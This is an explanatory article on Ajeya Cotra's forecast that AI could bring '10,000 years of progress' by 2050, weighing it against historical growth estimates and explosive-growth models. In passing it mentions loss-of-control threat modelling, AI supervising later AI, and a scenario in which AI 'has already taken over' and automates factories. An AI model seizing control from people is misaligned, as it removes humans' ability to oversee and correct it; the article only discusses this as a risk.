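# Ajeya Cotra's forecast that AI could bring 10,000 years of progress by 2050

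## What did Ajeya Cotra say, and what chain of events does she expect?

Ajeya Cotra is a researcher who forecasts how fast artificial intelligence (AI) will advance and studies the dangers it may bring. In an interview released by the 80,000 Hours podcast in February 2026, she said there was a "pretty good chance" that the world of 2050 will look as different from today's as today's does from the hunter-gatherer era. She expects this change to come from AI that automates all intellectual activity. The podcast's host, Rob Wiblin, told her that thoughtful estimates of AI's effect on the economy range from an extra 0.3 percentage points of growth a year to growth that peaks at 1,000% a year or more, and that people at the two extremes have heard each other's reasons without changing their minds.

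Cotra has a degree in electrical engineering and computer sciences from the University of California, Berkeley. In 2016 she joined GiveWell, which evaluates charities, and Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organisation now called Coefficient Giving. She began working on AI there in 2018 and spent years writing long research reports before she made any grants. In 2024 she led its funding of technical AI safety research. One programme from that period put about $25 million into harder tests of AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks such as booking a flight. She was still a senior advisor there when she spoke to Wiblin. She has since joined METR, an organisation that evaluates what AI models can do. According to METR's staff page, she works on threat modelling and risk assessment for scenarios in which people lose control of advanced AI. METR has accepted no funding from AI companies,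 though it uses free access to models.

Wiblin and Cotra recorded the conversation on 20 October 2025, and he released it as an episode of the podcast on 17 February 2026. They mostly discuss the leading AI companies' shared plan to have AI do much of the work of keeping later AI under control. Cotra gives her forecast early on, as background, without presenting a model or calculation and before any evidence from 2026 was available.

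### The wording of the forecast

Cotra was describing people who have stopped caring whether artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all the intellectual work people can do, arrives soon. These people expect roughly as much change from 2025 to 2050 as from 2000 to 2025, which she called a moderate amount. They think AGI, if it comes, will merely continue that mild improvement. Cotra expected much more change, saying, "It's like 10,000 years of progress rather than 25 years of progress."

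Cotra gave no number for the "pretty good chance", and nothing else in the interview clarifies whether she meant, say, 30% or 70%. She started with how different the world would look, using the hunter-gatherer era for comparison. The figure of 10,000 years restates that comparison, and her word "like" shows that it is a rough equivalent. Taken literally, it would mean progress at 400 times the usual pace.

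Shorter versions tend to lose some of this. In a common paraphrase, self-improving AGI delivers thousands of years of progress in 25. This turns a probability into a plain prediction and changes the cause. Cotra expects AI to improve AI as one part of the process, but the cause she gave was broader, the automation of every kind of intellectual work, from virology to managing a factory. The Cognitive Revolution's *It's Crunch Time*, a repost of the interview on another podcast, also has self-improvement in its title, abbreviated as RSI (recursive self-improvement). The Lifeboat Foundation reposted the episode under a headline in which we "could" get 10,000 years of "technological progress" by 2050. "Could" is weaker than "pretty good chance", and she did not say "technological", although the headline puts the word in quotation marks. Wiblin's own summary also differs a little. He wrote of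 a "meaningful chance", of the next 23 years, and of change "thanks to" the arrival of AGI, a term Cotra tries not to use.

### Why she distrusts the word AGI

Her reason for avoiding it comes partly from a panel she sat on in December 2024 at the DealBook Summit, a business conference in New York. Kevin Roose, a technology columnist, moderated. The session, which the New York Times recorded as *The A.I. Revolution* (2024), had ten participants, including Jack Clark of the AI company Anthropic, Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, Peter Lee of Microsoft Research, Josh Woodward of Google, two venture investors and a law professor.

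As Cotra recalled it, Roose asked near the start whether AGI, which he defined as AI that can do everything humans can do, was more likely than not by 2030. Seven or eight of the ten people on stage raised their hands. Cotra didn't raise hers, because she expected AGI somewhat later. A couple of questions later, Roose asked whether AI would create or destroy more jobs over the next ten years. Eight people, again not including Cotra, said it would create more. If she remembered the counts correctly, at least six of the other nine people held both opinions.

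Both opinions could be true. AGI might arrive in 2030 and employers might take years to adopt it, or customers might go on paying for human company and human craft. But Cotra says that when she pressed the panellists, they offered neither explanation and instead retreated to asking what AGI really means. They said that we more or less have it already and that people keep raising the standard for it.

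From this she concluded that "AGI" now has two meanings. The futurists who first used the term meant something extreme. Venture capitalists, she thinks, tend to apply it to something like GPT-5, the OpenAI model that was current when she spoke. People then see AGI in the milder sense, notice little change in the world, and infer that AGI is not a big deal. That inference uses evidence about existing chatbots to judge a technology that would do all intellectual work, whose effects nobody has yet observed. The story is weak evidence of how business people talk, since it is one show of hands recalled ten months later, and it doesn't show who is right about AI.

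Cotra soon found a second example in a claim by the commentator Dean Ball, who had suggested that Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 was basically AGI, or at least met OpenAI's definition: "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work." Cotra disagreed in *Self-sufficient AI* (2026), posted on 5 January. She said the model could not yet run a vending machine at a profit, for instance, and that AI agents still lagged behind people at learning on the job and at flexible long-term memory. But she did not think the dispute was worth much. She wrote that the term AGI "practically begs to be watered down". Phrases such as "virtually all" and "cognitive tasks" let two people agree on the wording while picturing very different machines.

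### The sequence she expects

When Wiblin asked what she thinks is most likely to happen, Cotra therefore used a narrower term. She said that "top-human-expert-dominating AI" would probably arrive in the early 2030s. This is AI that does any task possible from a remote computer better than the best human experts in the relevant field, such as virology or software engineering.

The term comes from Ryan Greenblatt, another AI researcher. In *A breakdown of AI capability levels focused on AI R&D* he added conditions on speed and price: the AI must work at least twice as fast as the experts and cost no more than about five times as much. He compares it with experts who have only the AI tools available by January 2023, since experts with newer tools might simply pass on the AI's own answers. One commenter objected that some engineers deep in the chip supply chain know things about their own operation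 that an AI would need perhaps a month on the job to learn. Under a strict reading, AI could therefore reach the milestone long after it had passed people at everything important. Greenblatt replied that he now sets aside narrow experience of that kind. This exemption is a drawback for Cotra's forecast, because those engineers hold some of the jobs that AI must take over in the later steps.

Cotra expects weaker systems to have changed the world a good deal by the time such AI exists. The most important change is the automation of AI R&D, the research and engineering that produces better AI systems. AI may be able to do all of this work before it can beat every expert at everything else. If a leading company reaches that point, Cotra thinks the AI progress otherwise expected over 10, 20 or 30 years might take a year or two, or even six months. Her default picture is that it takes about twelve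 months to go from automated AI research to AI vastly beyond human ability. A period like this, in which AI improves AI and each improvement speeds up the next, is usually called an intelligence explosion.

The steps so far all happen on computers, but the next one is physical. AI that outthinks every expert could at first direct human workers, who would build robots for it to operate. Cotra expects this whether people are still in control or AI has already taken over, since either would want to automate physical work too. She guessed that "maybe within a year, maybe within a couple years," AI would control enough machinery for AI and robots to run the factories that make AI's chips, repair those factories and gather the raw materials.

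She gave less support for this step than for the others. She said that robotics seems to her to be moving quickly whenever she checks on it, and that large models, a lot of data and imitation learning are driving it, as they are in the rest of AI. She also said she has "pretty wide uncertainty" about how hard the physical side will be.

After that, growth continues until it meets physical limits. In *Self-sufficient AI*, Cotra imagined AI systems that first make their code more efficient so they can run more copies of themselves on existing chips. Once they can't gain any more that way, they mine quartz, make silicon wafers, etch chips, and put up buildings and power plants. Whenever energy sources or materials ran short, they would have to find new ones, which means discovering new science. Eventually, the hardware might be microscopic machines that copy themselves within hours, as bacteria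 do, from common elements such as carbon and oxygen.

This puts her between two other views she described to Wiblin. In the mainstream view, people in 2050 live longer, medicine is somewhat better and the population is slightly larger. At the opposite extreme she placed the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which someone rather suddenly creates a superintelligence, an AI so far above us that we are like mice or ants beside it, and it transforms the physical world almost at once. Cotra expects the change to happen in stages that take months or years.

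If expert-beating AI came in 2032 and robots closed the loop two years later, sixteen years would remain before 2050, and most of the "10,000 years" of progress would have to fit into them. A five-year delay would not by itself rule out the forecast. So she could decline to raise her hand for AGI by 2030 and still expect far more change by mid-century than the people who raised theirs. But if the outcome requires every step, it cannot be more probable than the least certain step, which by her own account is the physical one.

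In a later post in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, Cotra restated the sequence in a form that is easier to check. She asked what would happen to output in a line of work if all its people vanished. Today, output in every major sector would fall to nothing. A modern farm's machines, for example, would sit idle. She calls the first point at which machines could keep the work going without people, even if poorly, "adequacy". "Parity" comes when losing the AI would slow the work more than losing the people. At "supremacy", the work would go faster without the people. Chess is already at that stage, since a human partner adds nothing to a chess computer.

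She applies the three thresholds first to AI research and then to AI production, which covers chips, the factories and equipment that make them, and the power supply. She wrote that parity in research would in effect increase the number of researchers advancing AI from thousands to millions. The resulting AI would learn new skills, including how to operate robots, mine ore and manufacture semiconductors, from far less data than current systems need. Automating production would then mainly require installing AI in enough places and building enough machines for it to work with.

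The interview did not include this connection between brilliant software and working factories, which is also the part people dispute most. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra debated it with Timothy B. Lee, who writes the newsletter Understanding AI. The magazine that published their exchange described her as thinking self-sustaining AI is "nearly imminent", and Lee as believing it might never happen.

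### Three loops that could drive it

Cotra recommended to Wiblin the article *Three types of intelligence explosion*, by Tom Davidson of the research organisation Forethought. Davidson describes three separate feedback loops. In each, AI does work that leads to more or better AI, which then does the next round of work.

The first feedback loop is in software. AI finds a more efficient design for AI models, or gathers better data to train them on, and the improved models then look for the next improvement. This loop needs compute, the computing power used to train AI, run it and test research ideas, but it can run on existing chips and needs no new factory. That makes it the most likely loop to start first and the fastest to repeat.

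A second loop involves chip technology. AI designs better chips, each new chip supplies more compute than the last, and the extra compute runs more AI to design chips. The design work is largely intellectual, but its results arrive more slowly than a software change because someone has to manufacture the chips first.

The third is chip production, in which AI and robots build more chip factories, the machines inside them, the machines that make those machines, and so on down to the mines. The new factories make more chips, which run more AI to direct the building. Cotra said people rarely discuss how hard it would be to automate this entire chain, because that would come after the automation of software.

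Someone can accept one loop and reject another, and might believe that AI will soon do all software research but that factories and mines will still change at a human pace for decades. That person would expect extraordinary AI in a fairly familiar physical world. Cotra's comparison with the hunter-gatherer era implies that the physical world would change greatly too, since farms, cities and power grids are a large part of what separates us from hunter-gatherers.

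A closed loop also does not have to speed up. If improvements become harder to find faster than AI gets better at finding them, progress slows even though AI is doing all the work. If AI's ability grows faster than the difficulty, growth is super-exponential, meaning that the percentage rate itself rises. Cotra's example was something that grows at 2%, then at 4%, then at 8%. A quantity growing at a steady 2% a year doubles in about 35 years, compared with about 18 years at 4% and about nine at 8%.

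She used the example to explain why a leading AI company might pull away from its rivals. If two companies follow the same path a year apart, the leader stays 2% larger as long as growth holds at 2% a year. If the growth rate doubles every year, the lead widens from 2% to 4% to 8%, even though the follower is still only a year behind.

Leading economies have grown at about 2% a year for the past 100 to 150 years, and people who expect little from AI tend to start from that figure. Those who expect faster growth, a view to which Cotra said she is "partial", reply that the 2% rate comes from economies in which people have to do the work. They think that once AI and robots could do everything needed to make more AI and robots, only physical constraints would limit growth, and those may not be the constraints that have held human economies to 2%.

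## How much change is "10,000 years of progress"?

Cotra's figure can mean two things. On the historical reading, it means as much change as people have seen since about 8000 BC, around the time farming began. Most of those years brought very little progress. On the constant-pace reading, it means what scientists and engineers would achieve in 10,000 years at their present pace. Achieving that by 2050 would take 400 years of present-day progress in every calendar year, compared with very roughly 12 to 23 on the historical reading.

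### Which reading fits her words

Most of what she told Wiblin fits the historical reading. She introduced the figure with the comparison to hunter-gatherers, and farming first began to replace hunting and gathering about 10,000 years ago. Wiblin also understood her that way, since his summary compares the next 23 years with the changes humanity faced in the last 10,000 years. She also told him that growth was perhaps 0.1% a year in 3000 BC, against 2% now, so she plainly doesn't think people made as much progress in an ancient year as they do in a modern one.

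But in the other half of her sentence, she compared the 10,000 years with 25 years at the recent pace, like those from 2000 to 2025. If both numbers use the same unit, she meant the constant-pace reading.

In *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, published five days before the interview, Cotra (2026) defined a year of progress in the same way, as a year's advance at the old human-driven pace. She writes there of decades and centuries of progress, but never of 10,000 years. She welcomes a slowdown that would give people a year or two with the technology of 2100 before the technology of 2200 arrives. Even with that slowdown, each calendar year would bring 50 to 100 years of progress. At that rate, the period from 2032 to 2050 would bring 900 to 1,800 years of progress, which is more than the historical reading requires but far short of 10,000.

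So the historical reading is better supported, and the constant-pace reading is probably an accident of phrasing. The constant-pace reading is still worth working through, because it is the one people are left with when they quote the number without the comparison to hunter-gatherers.

### 10,000 years at today's pace

Ten thousand years of progress over 25 years averages 400 years of progress per calendar year. If progress doesn't speed up until 2032, the remaining 18 years would have to average about 555, or a year and a half of progress every day.

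"10,000 years of progress" cannot refer to economic output. An economy that grows at 2% a year for 10,000 years ends up about 10^86 times as large. To fit that into 25 years, output would have to grow by about 275,000% a year. Even the extreme forecasts that Wiblin described to Cotra had growth peaking at thousands of percent.

In *This Can't Go On*, Holden Karnofsky, who was Cotra's manager at Open Philanthropy, works out where such growth would have to stop. If the world economy grew at 2% a year, it would be 3 × 10^70 times its present size after 8,200 years. Our galaxy probably has fewer than 10^70 atoms, and nobody could travel beyond it in that time without going faster than light, so each atom would have to support several economies the size of today's world economy. Energy would limit growth sooner. If energy use grew by 2.3% a year, people would need the whole output of the sun within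 1,400 years and that of every star in the galaxy within 2,500.

Some readers objected that economic value doesn't have to be material, so people could become ever more creative and keep improving their lives without using more resources. Karnofsky responds to this objection in *More on "multiple world-size economies per atom"*. He had already granted in the original essay that one can imagine a civilisation's worth of value per atom, but he thought it would take a far more radical transformation than anything in history so far, and he wouldn't bet on it. It seems much more likely to him that people will run out of new insights and resources first.

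None of this counts against very fast growth over a short period, and Karnofsky thinks explosive growth is a real possibility. His limit is about 230 doublings above today's economy. Measured in economic output, the constant-pace reading exceeds this limit because it requires 286 doublings, while the historical reading requires only about 17.

### As much change as since 8000 BC

Quantifying the historical reading requires estimating what the world produced before anyone kept accounts. What We Owe the Future's *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023), a review of the available data, found only two attempts that come close to best practice: the Maddison Project, a database of historical incomes, and the work of the economist Brad DeLong.

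DeLong (1998), in *Estimates of World GDP, One Million B.C.*, multiplied estimates of population and output per person. Nobody recorded incomes in prehistory, so he inferred them from population growth. Between the early 19th century and the Second World War, population grew faster when output per person was higher, and he assumed that this had always been true. He then added a fourfold allowance for new kinds of goods, because about three-quarters of today's spending is on things that did not exist in 1800. DeLong wrote that he would be extremely unhappy if he kept his income but could buy only the kinds of things people made in 1800.

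His estimates put world output at $430 million in 8000 BC and $41 trillion in 2000, both in 1990 dollars. That is a 95,000-fold rise, or 24,000-fold without the allowance for new goods. Much of the rise came from population, which grew about 1,400-fold. Output per person grew 68-fold with the allowance and 17-fold without it.

David Roodman's *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020) started 2,000 years earlier and got a similar answer. Roodman, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, estimated gross world product (the value of everything the world economy produces in a year) in 10,000 BC by multiplying a population of 4 million by $400 a year each, a standard figure for bare subsistence. The result was $1.6 billion. Gross world product in 2019 was $73.6 trillion, or 46,000 times as much.

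Cotra's claim is about progress, so an estimate of technology may suit it better than an estimate of output. In *The False Calm Before Steam*, DeLong builds a rough index of technology by multiplying average income by the square root of population. The square root is a compromise, because more people strain the supply of land and other resources but also contribute labor and ideas. He doesn't insist on that exact choice, and he calls the results guesses. With technology in 1870 set at 1, the index rises from 0.062 in 8000 BC to 27.1 in 2024, a 437-fold increase.

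| Estimate | Total rise | Equivalent years at the modern growth rate | Yearly growth needed to repeat it in 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeLong, world output since 8000 BC | 95,000-fold | 580 | 58% |
| The same, without the allowance for new goods | 24,000-fold | 510 | 50% |
| Roodman, world output since 10,000 BC | 46,000-fold | 540 | 54% |
| DeLong, technology since 8000 BC | 437-fold | 290 | 28% |

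At the modern growth rates in the table, 2% a year for output and 2.1% for technology, the change since the hunter-gatherer era amounts to between 290 and 580 years of growth, depending on the estimate. The total is so small because most of the early millennia added almost nothing. In DeLong's index, technology improved by about 31% between 8000 BC and 3000 BC, which would take 13 years at the modern rate. The index rose more from 1870 to 2024 than from 8000 BC to 1870. Karnofsky found a similar pattern in Isaac Asimov's chronology of science and discovery, which begins in 4 million BC but spends 553 of its 654 pages on the years after 1500. He acknowledges that such books may favour the recent past.

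No plausible correction to the historical data brings the count to 10,000 years at the modern pace. The early figures could easily be wrong by a factor of ten, but because growth compounds, that would change the count by only about 116 years. DeLong (2026), in *Econ 210a :: Why the Agrarian Age Stayed Poor*, tried a much more generous measure that also multiplies by the variety of goods people can buy and by how long they live. It makes people today 640 times as rich as their preindustrial ancestors instead of 16 times, though he doubted that a number like 640 means much beyond a difference so large that it has become one of kind. Even that fortyfold adjustment adds fewer than 200 years to the count.

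The historical reading is still a very strong claim. Growth of 2% a year makes an economy 1.64 times as large after 25 years. A 10,000-fold rise in the same time requires growth of about 45% a year, and a 100,000-fold rise requires about 58%. If growth stays at 2% until 2032, the required rates after that are about 66% and 88%. No country has ever sustained growth close to the required rates.

A smaller rise in output might be enough for the comparison to hold, at least for the life of an ordinary person. Growth of 30% a year for 25 years would multiply output by about 700. Philip Trammell, an economist at the research organisation Epoch AI, notes in *GDP and prosperity across technology paths* (2026) that this is in some sense a wider gap than the one between a middle-class life today and bare subsistence.

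### The trouble with measuring progress by output

Trammell mainly argues that technology could advance explosively even if measured output did not. Statisticians calculate growth in real GDP, a country's output after correcting for inflation, by averaging the growth in the quantity of each good, weighted by its share of spending. If people spend 20% of their money on a good and its quantity rises by 1%, that adds 0.2% to real GDP. When a good becomes nearly free, people usually spend almost nothing on it, so further growth in its quantity adds little to real GDP.

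A commenter on Wiblin's post gave the example of AI-generated video. The world has vastly more of it than ten years ago, but it costs so little to make that it adds almost nothing to GDP. GDP may also miss much of the growth in AI itself. Conversable Economist's *Is GDP Failing to Capture AI* (2026) reports that US AI output, adjusted for better chips and algorithms, is growing more than twentyfold a year, while the spending that GDP records is growing much more slowly.

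The problem is older than computers. The economist William Nordhaus tracked the price of light rather than the price of candles or bulbs. According to the San Francisco Fed's *How Fast Is Modern Economic Growth?*, he concluded that standard price indices would miss the large productivity gains that came whenever one kind of lighting replaced another.

Trammell takes the point to its extreme with a model in which every good eventually becomes free and unlimited. Digital copies of the *Canterbury Tales* are already like that. People spend their money on new books, which are still scarce, rather than on more copies of the *Tales*. In the model, spending keeps moving to newer goods, and measured growth stays constant for ever while one product after another becomes unlimited.

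He finds the case for explosive GDP growth powerful if robots can build everything, including more robots, but he puts about even odds on growth peaking at no more than ten times its current rate. At ten times today's 2%, or 20% a year, output would grow about 95-fold in 25 years, far short of 10,000-fold by 2050. People in that half of his forecast could still be living with technology as strange to us as ours would be to a hunter-gatherer, so low GDP growth would be evidence against Cotra's forecast but couldn't refute it.

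That creates a problem for her side too, because a forecast consistent with any GDP figure is hard to test. The commenter on Wiblin's post proposed that futurists stop talking about economic growth and predict physical output or energy use instead. The commenter thought many economists would readily accept that AI might raise energy use a thousandfold, for example by making nuclear fusion work, but would rightly doubt a thousandfold rise in measured GDP.

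Energy can be measured without knowing any prices, and it suits the part of Cotra's forecast about factories, mines and power plants. It measures the rest poorly, because a better chip does more with less power and a new vaccine requires hardly any energy. Trammell would use energy to track how fast civilisation is using up the resources of the universe, and other measures to track how well off people are. He expects no single index to serve every purpose.

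### Cotra's own yardstick

Cotra measures progress in physical technology rather than economic output. In a footnote to her February post, she calls gross world product an important yardstick but says using it adds complications that aren't necessary for her basic argument. Her starting point is the average rate at which people have made discoveries and improved existing processes over the last 20 years or so, across computer hardware, batteries, materials, industrial chemistry, robotics and spacecraft. She then asks how many years of progress at that rate these fields would make in each calendar year once AI could do all of their intellectual work.

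If batteries had been improving by 5% a year, a year in which they improved by 63% would count as ten years of progress, because 5% a year compounds to 63% over ten years. This method works well for things that people already make and measure, but less well for inventions with no earlier trend, such as machines that copy themselves, where someone has to guess how long human researchers would have needed. It also leaves out medicine, farming and government, which account for a good deal of the difference between us and hunter-gatherers.

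Cotra uses the yardstick to compare three future scenarios. In all three, AI automates the intellectual work of science in mid-2028, a date she chose for illustration.

In the fast takeoff, AI that does all AI research improves itself to an "unfathomably superhuman" level within months, while physical technology changes little. Then, within months, weeks or even days, the AI develops technologies that would have taken people centuries, such as digital copies of human brains and spacecraft that travel at close to the speed of light. By about 2030, the world would pass the three to six centuries of progress that the historical reading requires, two decades before the forecast's 2050 date.

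In the slow takeoff, AI still improves AI at an accelerating rate, but only once machines have also taken over the physical work of making chips and everything else that AI runs on. People would see signs of this in the physical world before a fully automated scientist existed. Even in this scenario, the world becomes unrecognisable within years. An average of 15 years of progress per calendar year from mid-2028 would add up to about 320 years by 2050, which meets the lowest of the historical estimates. Reaching 10,000 years over the same period would require an average of about 465.

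In the last scenario, there is no takeoff, and automated research either speeds up progress modestly or only prevents a slowdown. Even if it doubled the pace of progress from mid-2028, the world would see about 46 years' worth of progress between 2025 and 2050. That would be a noticeable change, comparable to the one since the late 1970s, but far smaller than the change since the hunter-gatherer era.

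The sequence Cotra described to Wiblin falls between the fast and slow pictures, but it would start in the early 2030s, later than in her charts. Her three charts share a starting date, but she says in another footnote that people who expect a slower takeoff probably also expect a later start. The disagreement about 2050 is therefore wider than the charts show.

### When there is little left to improve

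Measuring change in years of progress makes sense only while there is progress left to make. A solar panel that turns a quarter of the sunlight it receives into electricity can improve at most fourfold, and steady gains of 2% a year would reach that limit in 70 years. A spacecraft can approach the speed of light but not pass it. Cotra told 80,000 Hours that people who share her broad outlook expect technologies close to their physical limits in the coming decades. If reaching those limits would take, say, 1,000 years at today's pace, then even very capable AI could not produce 10,000 years of progress at that pace.

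The 10,000-year figure could be defended by measuring progress in the time humans would need to make it without AI. Human researchers might slow down as the easy discoveries ran out, and take 10,000 years to make the progress that would take 1,000 years at today's pace. AI that made the same progress by 2050 would then have done 10,000 years of human work. Trammell raises a similar doubt about the idea that robots working at 100 times human speed could fit the next thousand years of economic history into ten. Growth would be 100 times today's rate only if humans would have kept up today's rate for the full thousand years without robots, and he doesn't think that is obvious.

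Two people could agree on every detail of the world in 2050 and still disagree about whether it was 1,000 or 10,000 years ahead of ours, because the answer depends on how fast human researchers would have worked without AI. The comparison with hunter-gatherers doesn't have this problem, since anyone alive in 2050 could judge it by looking around.

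## Does the long history of economic growth support the forecast?

Cotra supports her forecast partly with the fact that growth has sped up before. If the world economy grew by perhaps 0.1% a year around 3000 BC and the richest economies now grow by about 2%, then growth is not fixed at 2% and something might raise it again. *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson, 2021) gives rough dates for when growth in gross world product first passed certain rates: 0.03% a year in 5000 BC, 0.3% in 1400 and 3% shortly after 1900. The first tenfold rise took 6,400 years and the second about 500. If a third followed the same pattern, growth would reach 30% a year within a few decades.

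Cotra told 80,000 Hours that the two sides draw on different periods of history. People who expect little from AI point out that electricity, washing machines, television and computers all arrived in the last 150 years without raising the growth rate of the leading economies. Many economists conclude that growth would have slowed without new inventions, and that AI will be the next one to keep it at 2% a year. People who expect a lot from AI look at the last 10,000 years. Both sides accept that the Industrial Revolution raised annual growth from well under 1% to about 2%, but they disagree about how reliable the earlier figures are and whether the same cause could speed up growth again.

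### Why more people could mean faster growth

The usual explanation is a feedback loop. A larger population has more people who come up with useful ideas, such as a better plough. Better tools and crops produce more food, which supports more people, who have still more ideas.

The loop works because any number of people can use an idea at once, a property economists call non-rivalry. A second farm needs its own ox, but it can copy the first farm's crop rotation. Roodman illustrates this with a toy economy that starts with one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology and produces one unit of output. If labour, capital and skills all double, output doubles, as if there were a second copy of the economy. If technology doubles too, output quadruples. The economy then has four times as much to reinvest, so in the next generation each input triples and output rises ninefold. In the generation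 after that, by the same arithmetic, output rises 49-fold.

This does not mean that the most populous countries should be the richest. In *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993), the economist Michael Kremer observed that Belgium had fewer people than Zaire but was rich because Belgians could use what people elsewhere had invented.

Economists describe the research half of the loop with an idea production function:

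dA/dt = δ · L^λ · A^φ

Here A is the level of technology, and dA/dt is the rate at which people add to it. L is the number of people looking for ideas, which in early history means everybody, and δ is how productive they are. The exponent λ (lambda) describes how the number of people searching affects how much they find. When λ is 1, twice as many people find twice as much. When it is below 1, they partly duplicate each other's work, and when it is above 1, they help each other. The exponent φ (phi) describes how existing technology affects the search. It is positive if old discoveries make new ones easier, and negative if new ones are harder because the easy discoveries have already been made.

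Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate of technology, δ · L^λ · A^(φ−1). If φ is below 1 and the number of researchers stays fixed, this rate falls as technology advances. If population instead rises in proportion to technology, so that L = cA for some constant c, the growth rate is δ · c^λ · A^(λ+φ−1). When λ + φ is greater than 1, the exponent on A is positive, so growth speeds up as technology advances. When the sum is exactly 1, growth is steady. When it is less than 1, growth slows down even though better technology still increases the population. In Kremer's model of a farming economy, population rises roughly with the cube of technology, which makes the condition for acceleration easier to meet.

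### Doublings that run into infinity

In the simplest case, where λ = 1 and φ = 1, the growth rate doubles whenever technology doubles, so each doubling takes half as long as the one before. If the first takes 1,000 years, the second takes 500, the third 250, and so on. The total never passes 2,000 years, however many doublings there are. After ten doublings, technology is about 1,000 times its starting level and about two years remain before the 2,000-year limit. After 20, it is about a million times its starting level and about 17 hours remain. In the model, infinitely many more doublings happen in those 17 hours.

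No real economy could do this. People would run out of energy or materials, or new inventions would take longer to spread than the model allows. Roodman points out that the equations treat innovation as infinitely small steps that each reach the whole world at once. The model must therefore fail at some point, but the infinity doesn't show whether this happens at 3% growth or at 300%.

Curves of this kind also have a poor record of predicting dates. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted one to 2,000 years of population figures and announced, presumably as a joke, that world population would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. Instead, population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and had halved by 2020. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* reports that a similar extrapolation of output, from points between 1300 and 1950, predicted explosive growth in the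 later 20th century.

### What the main studies found

Kremer tested the loop directly. If ideas come from people, and food limits population, then population should grow faster the larger it already is. He assembled population estimates from one million BC (125,000 people) to 1990 (5.3 billion), and found that population grew about half a percentage point a year faster for each additional billion people. The relation held over most of history and broke down only in the last few decades. Population size accounted for between 62% and 92% of the variation in growth rates, depending on how he weighted periods of different lengths.

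His second test used regions that rising seas had cut off from one another after the last ice age. The model implies that larger regions, which began with more people, should have advanced faster. By 1500 the Old World had the most advanced technology and about five people per square kilometre. The Americas came next, then mainland Australia, then Tasmania, where people had lost the skill of making bone tools. Technology followed the same order as land area, which would happen by chance one time in 24. But four regions are a small sample, and Davidson notes that Eurasia also had more plants and animals suitable for farming than Australia, which could explain part of the ranking.

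Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, thought that growth had come in steps. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998, revised 2000), he fitted three periods of steady growth to two million years of estimated world output. Output doubled about every 224,000 years among hunters and every 909 years among farmers. In his preferred version, the industrial economy is heading for a doubling every six years, although it took about 15 when he wrote. Growth in each new period was more than 100 times faster than in the last. If the next jump were as large, the economy would double every one to three weeks.

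Hanson had only three earlier speed-ups to generalise from, and for one of them he had to compare growth among hunters with the growth of animal brains. His estimates of when the next one would come were loose. One rule gave 1976 or 1996, when none happened, and another gave 2067 or later. In another version of the paper, he wrote that the record only "weakly" suggests a new growth mode within a century.

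Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, returned to smooth acceleration but allowed for luck, so that a plague or a lucky invention can shift the economy's whole later path. In his model, an exponent called B measures how strongly the growth rate depends on the size of the economy. Growth is steady if B is 0 and accelerates if B is above 0. Using output figures since 10,000 BC, he estimated B at 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05, which means that each doubling of the world economy raised its growth rate by about 46%. Most of the historical figures fall near the middle of the model's predicted range. When the model is run forward from 2019, output becomes infinite in 2047, give or take 16 years.

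These studies share much of their data, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent. DeLong built his output series on population figures that match Kremer's, and Hanson built on DeLong's series. For his starting figure in 10,000 BC, Roodman uses the same population as Kremer, 4 million. An error in the early population estimates would affect all of these studies.

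### Why the acceleration stopped

Growth in the leading economies stopped accelerating around 1900. Davidson attributes this to the demographic transition, the change from large families to small ones that began in rich countries around 1880. Until then, rising output had led to a larger population, but afterwards it made people richer, and they had fewer children.

In Kremer's full model, the acceleration itself causes this change. Human populations can grow by only a few per cent a year. Once technology improves too fast for population to keep up, income per person rises. Parents who earn more give up more income when they spend time on children, and they invest more in each child's education, so they have fewer children.

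The idea production function can also describe the period after the break. If the number of researchers grows at a rate n that no longer depends on output, technological growth settles at a rate of λn/(1−φ). With Kremer's values of λ = 1.2 and φ = 0.4, population growth of 1% a year gives technological growth of 2% a year. He chose these values to fit both the modern rate and the ancient record, so the match doesn't test the theory, but it shows that one equation can produce both accelerating growth in the past and steady growth today.

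The same formula implies that growth will fade if the number of researchers stops rising. Davidson gave about a 75% probability to explanations in which population growth ultimately drives modern economic growth, so he leans towards expecting a slowdown this century unless AI prevents it. But Roodman notes that population growth in the United States fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s, while growth in income per person hardly changed. A defender of these explanations can answer that research effort kept growing exponentially because a rising share of people went into research, though that share can't rise for ever.

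The break also makes Roodman's 2047 date weak evidence for Cotra's 2050 forecast. His model doesn't include AI, and it reaches infinite output by assuming that a bigger economy still speeds up growth as it did when bigger harvests meant more people.

### How AI workers could restart the loop

Davidson imagines Google announcing robots that can do any human job for less money. The L in the equation would then include machines as well as people, and society could spend output on building more machines. More output would again mean more workers and more ideas. Cotra sets the same condition, that machines replace people's physical work as well as their thinking.

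Machine workers would also not face the limit that ended the first acceleration. Raising and training a new human worker takes about two decades, so population could never grow fast enough to match very fast technical change. A factory can make chips as fast as its equipment and materials allow.

Growth could rise even without a surge of new ideas. Today, adding machines without adding workers brings less and less benefit. Extra laptops, for example, are useful only until everyone has one. If AI could replace both the laptop and its user, each new machine would add to output without needing a human operator, and the economy could reinvest the proceeds in more machines. Davidson found that many standard growth models, including ones built to explain steady growth, predict growth of more than 30% a year if machines can replace workers this well. These models already account for ideas getting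 harder to find.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), from Davidson's organisation Forethought, estimates that human research effort grows by less than 5% a year. The number of AI systems that companies could run at a given level of ability was growing about 25-fold a year, because the computing power available to run them rose 2.5-fold and the amount each system needed fell tenfold. If AI research effort ever equalled that of all human researchers and kept growing at such a rate, L would rise faster than at any time in history. But the growth in computing power depends on spending that has grown far faster than the economy. It cannot continue for long unless the economy begins to grow much faster too, which is the outcome in dispute.

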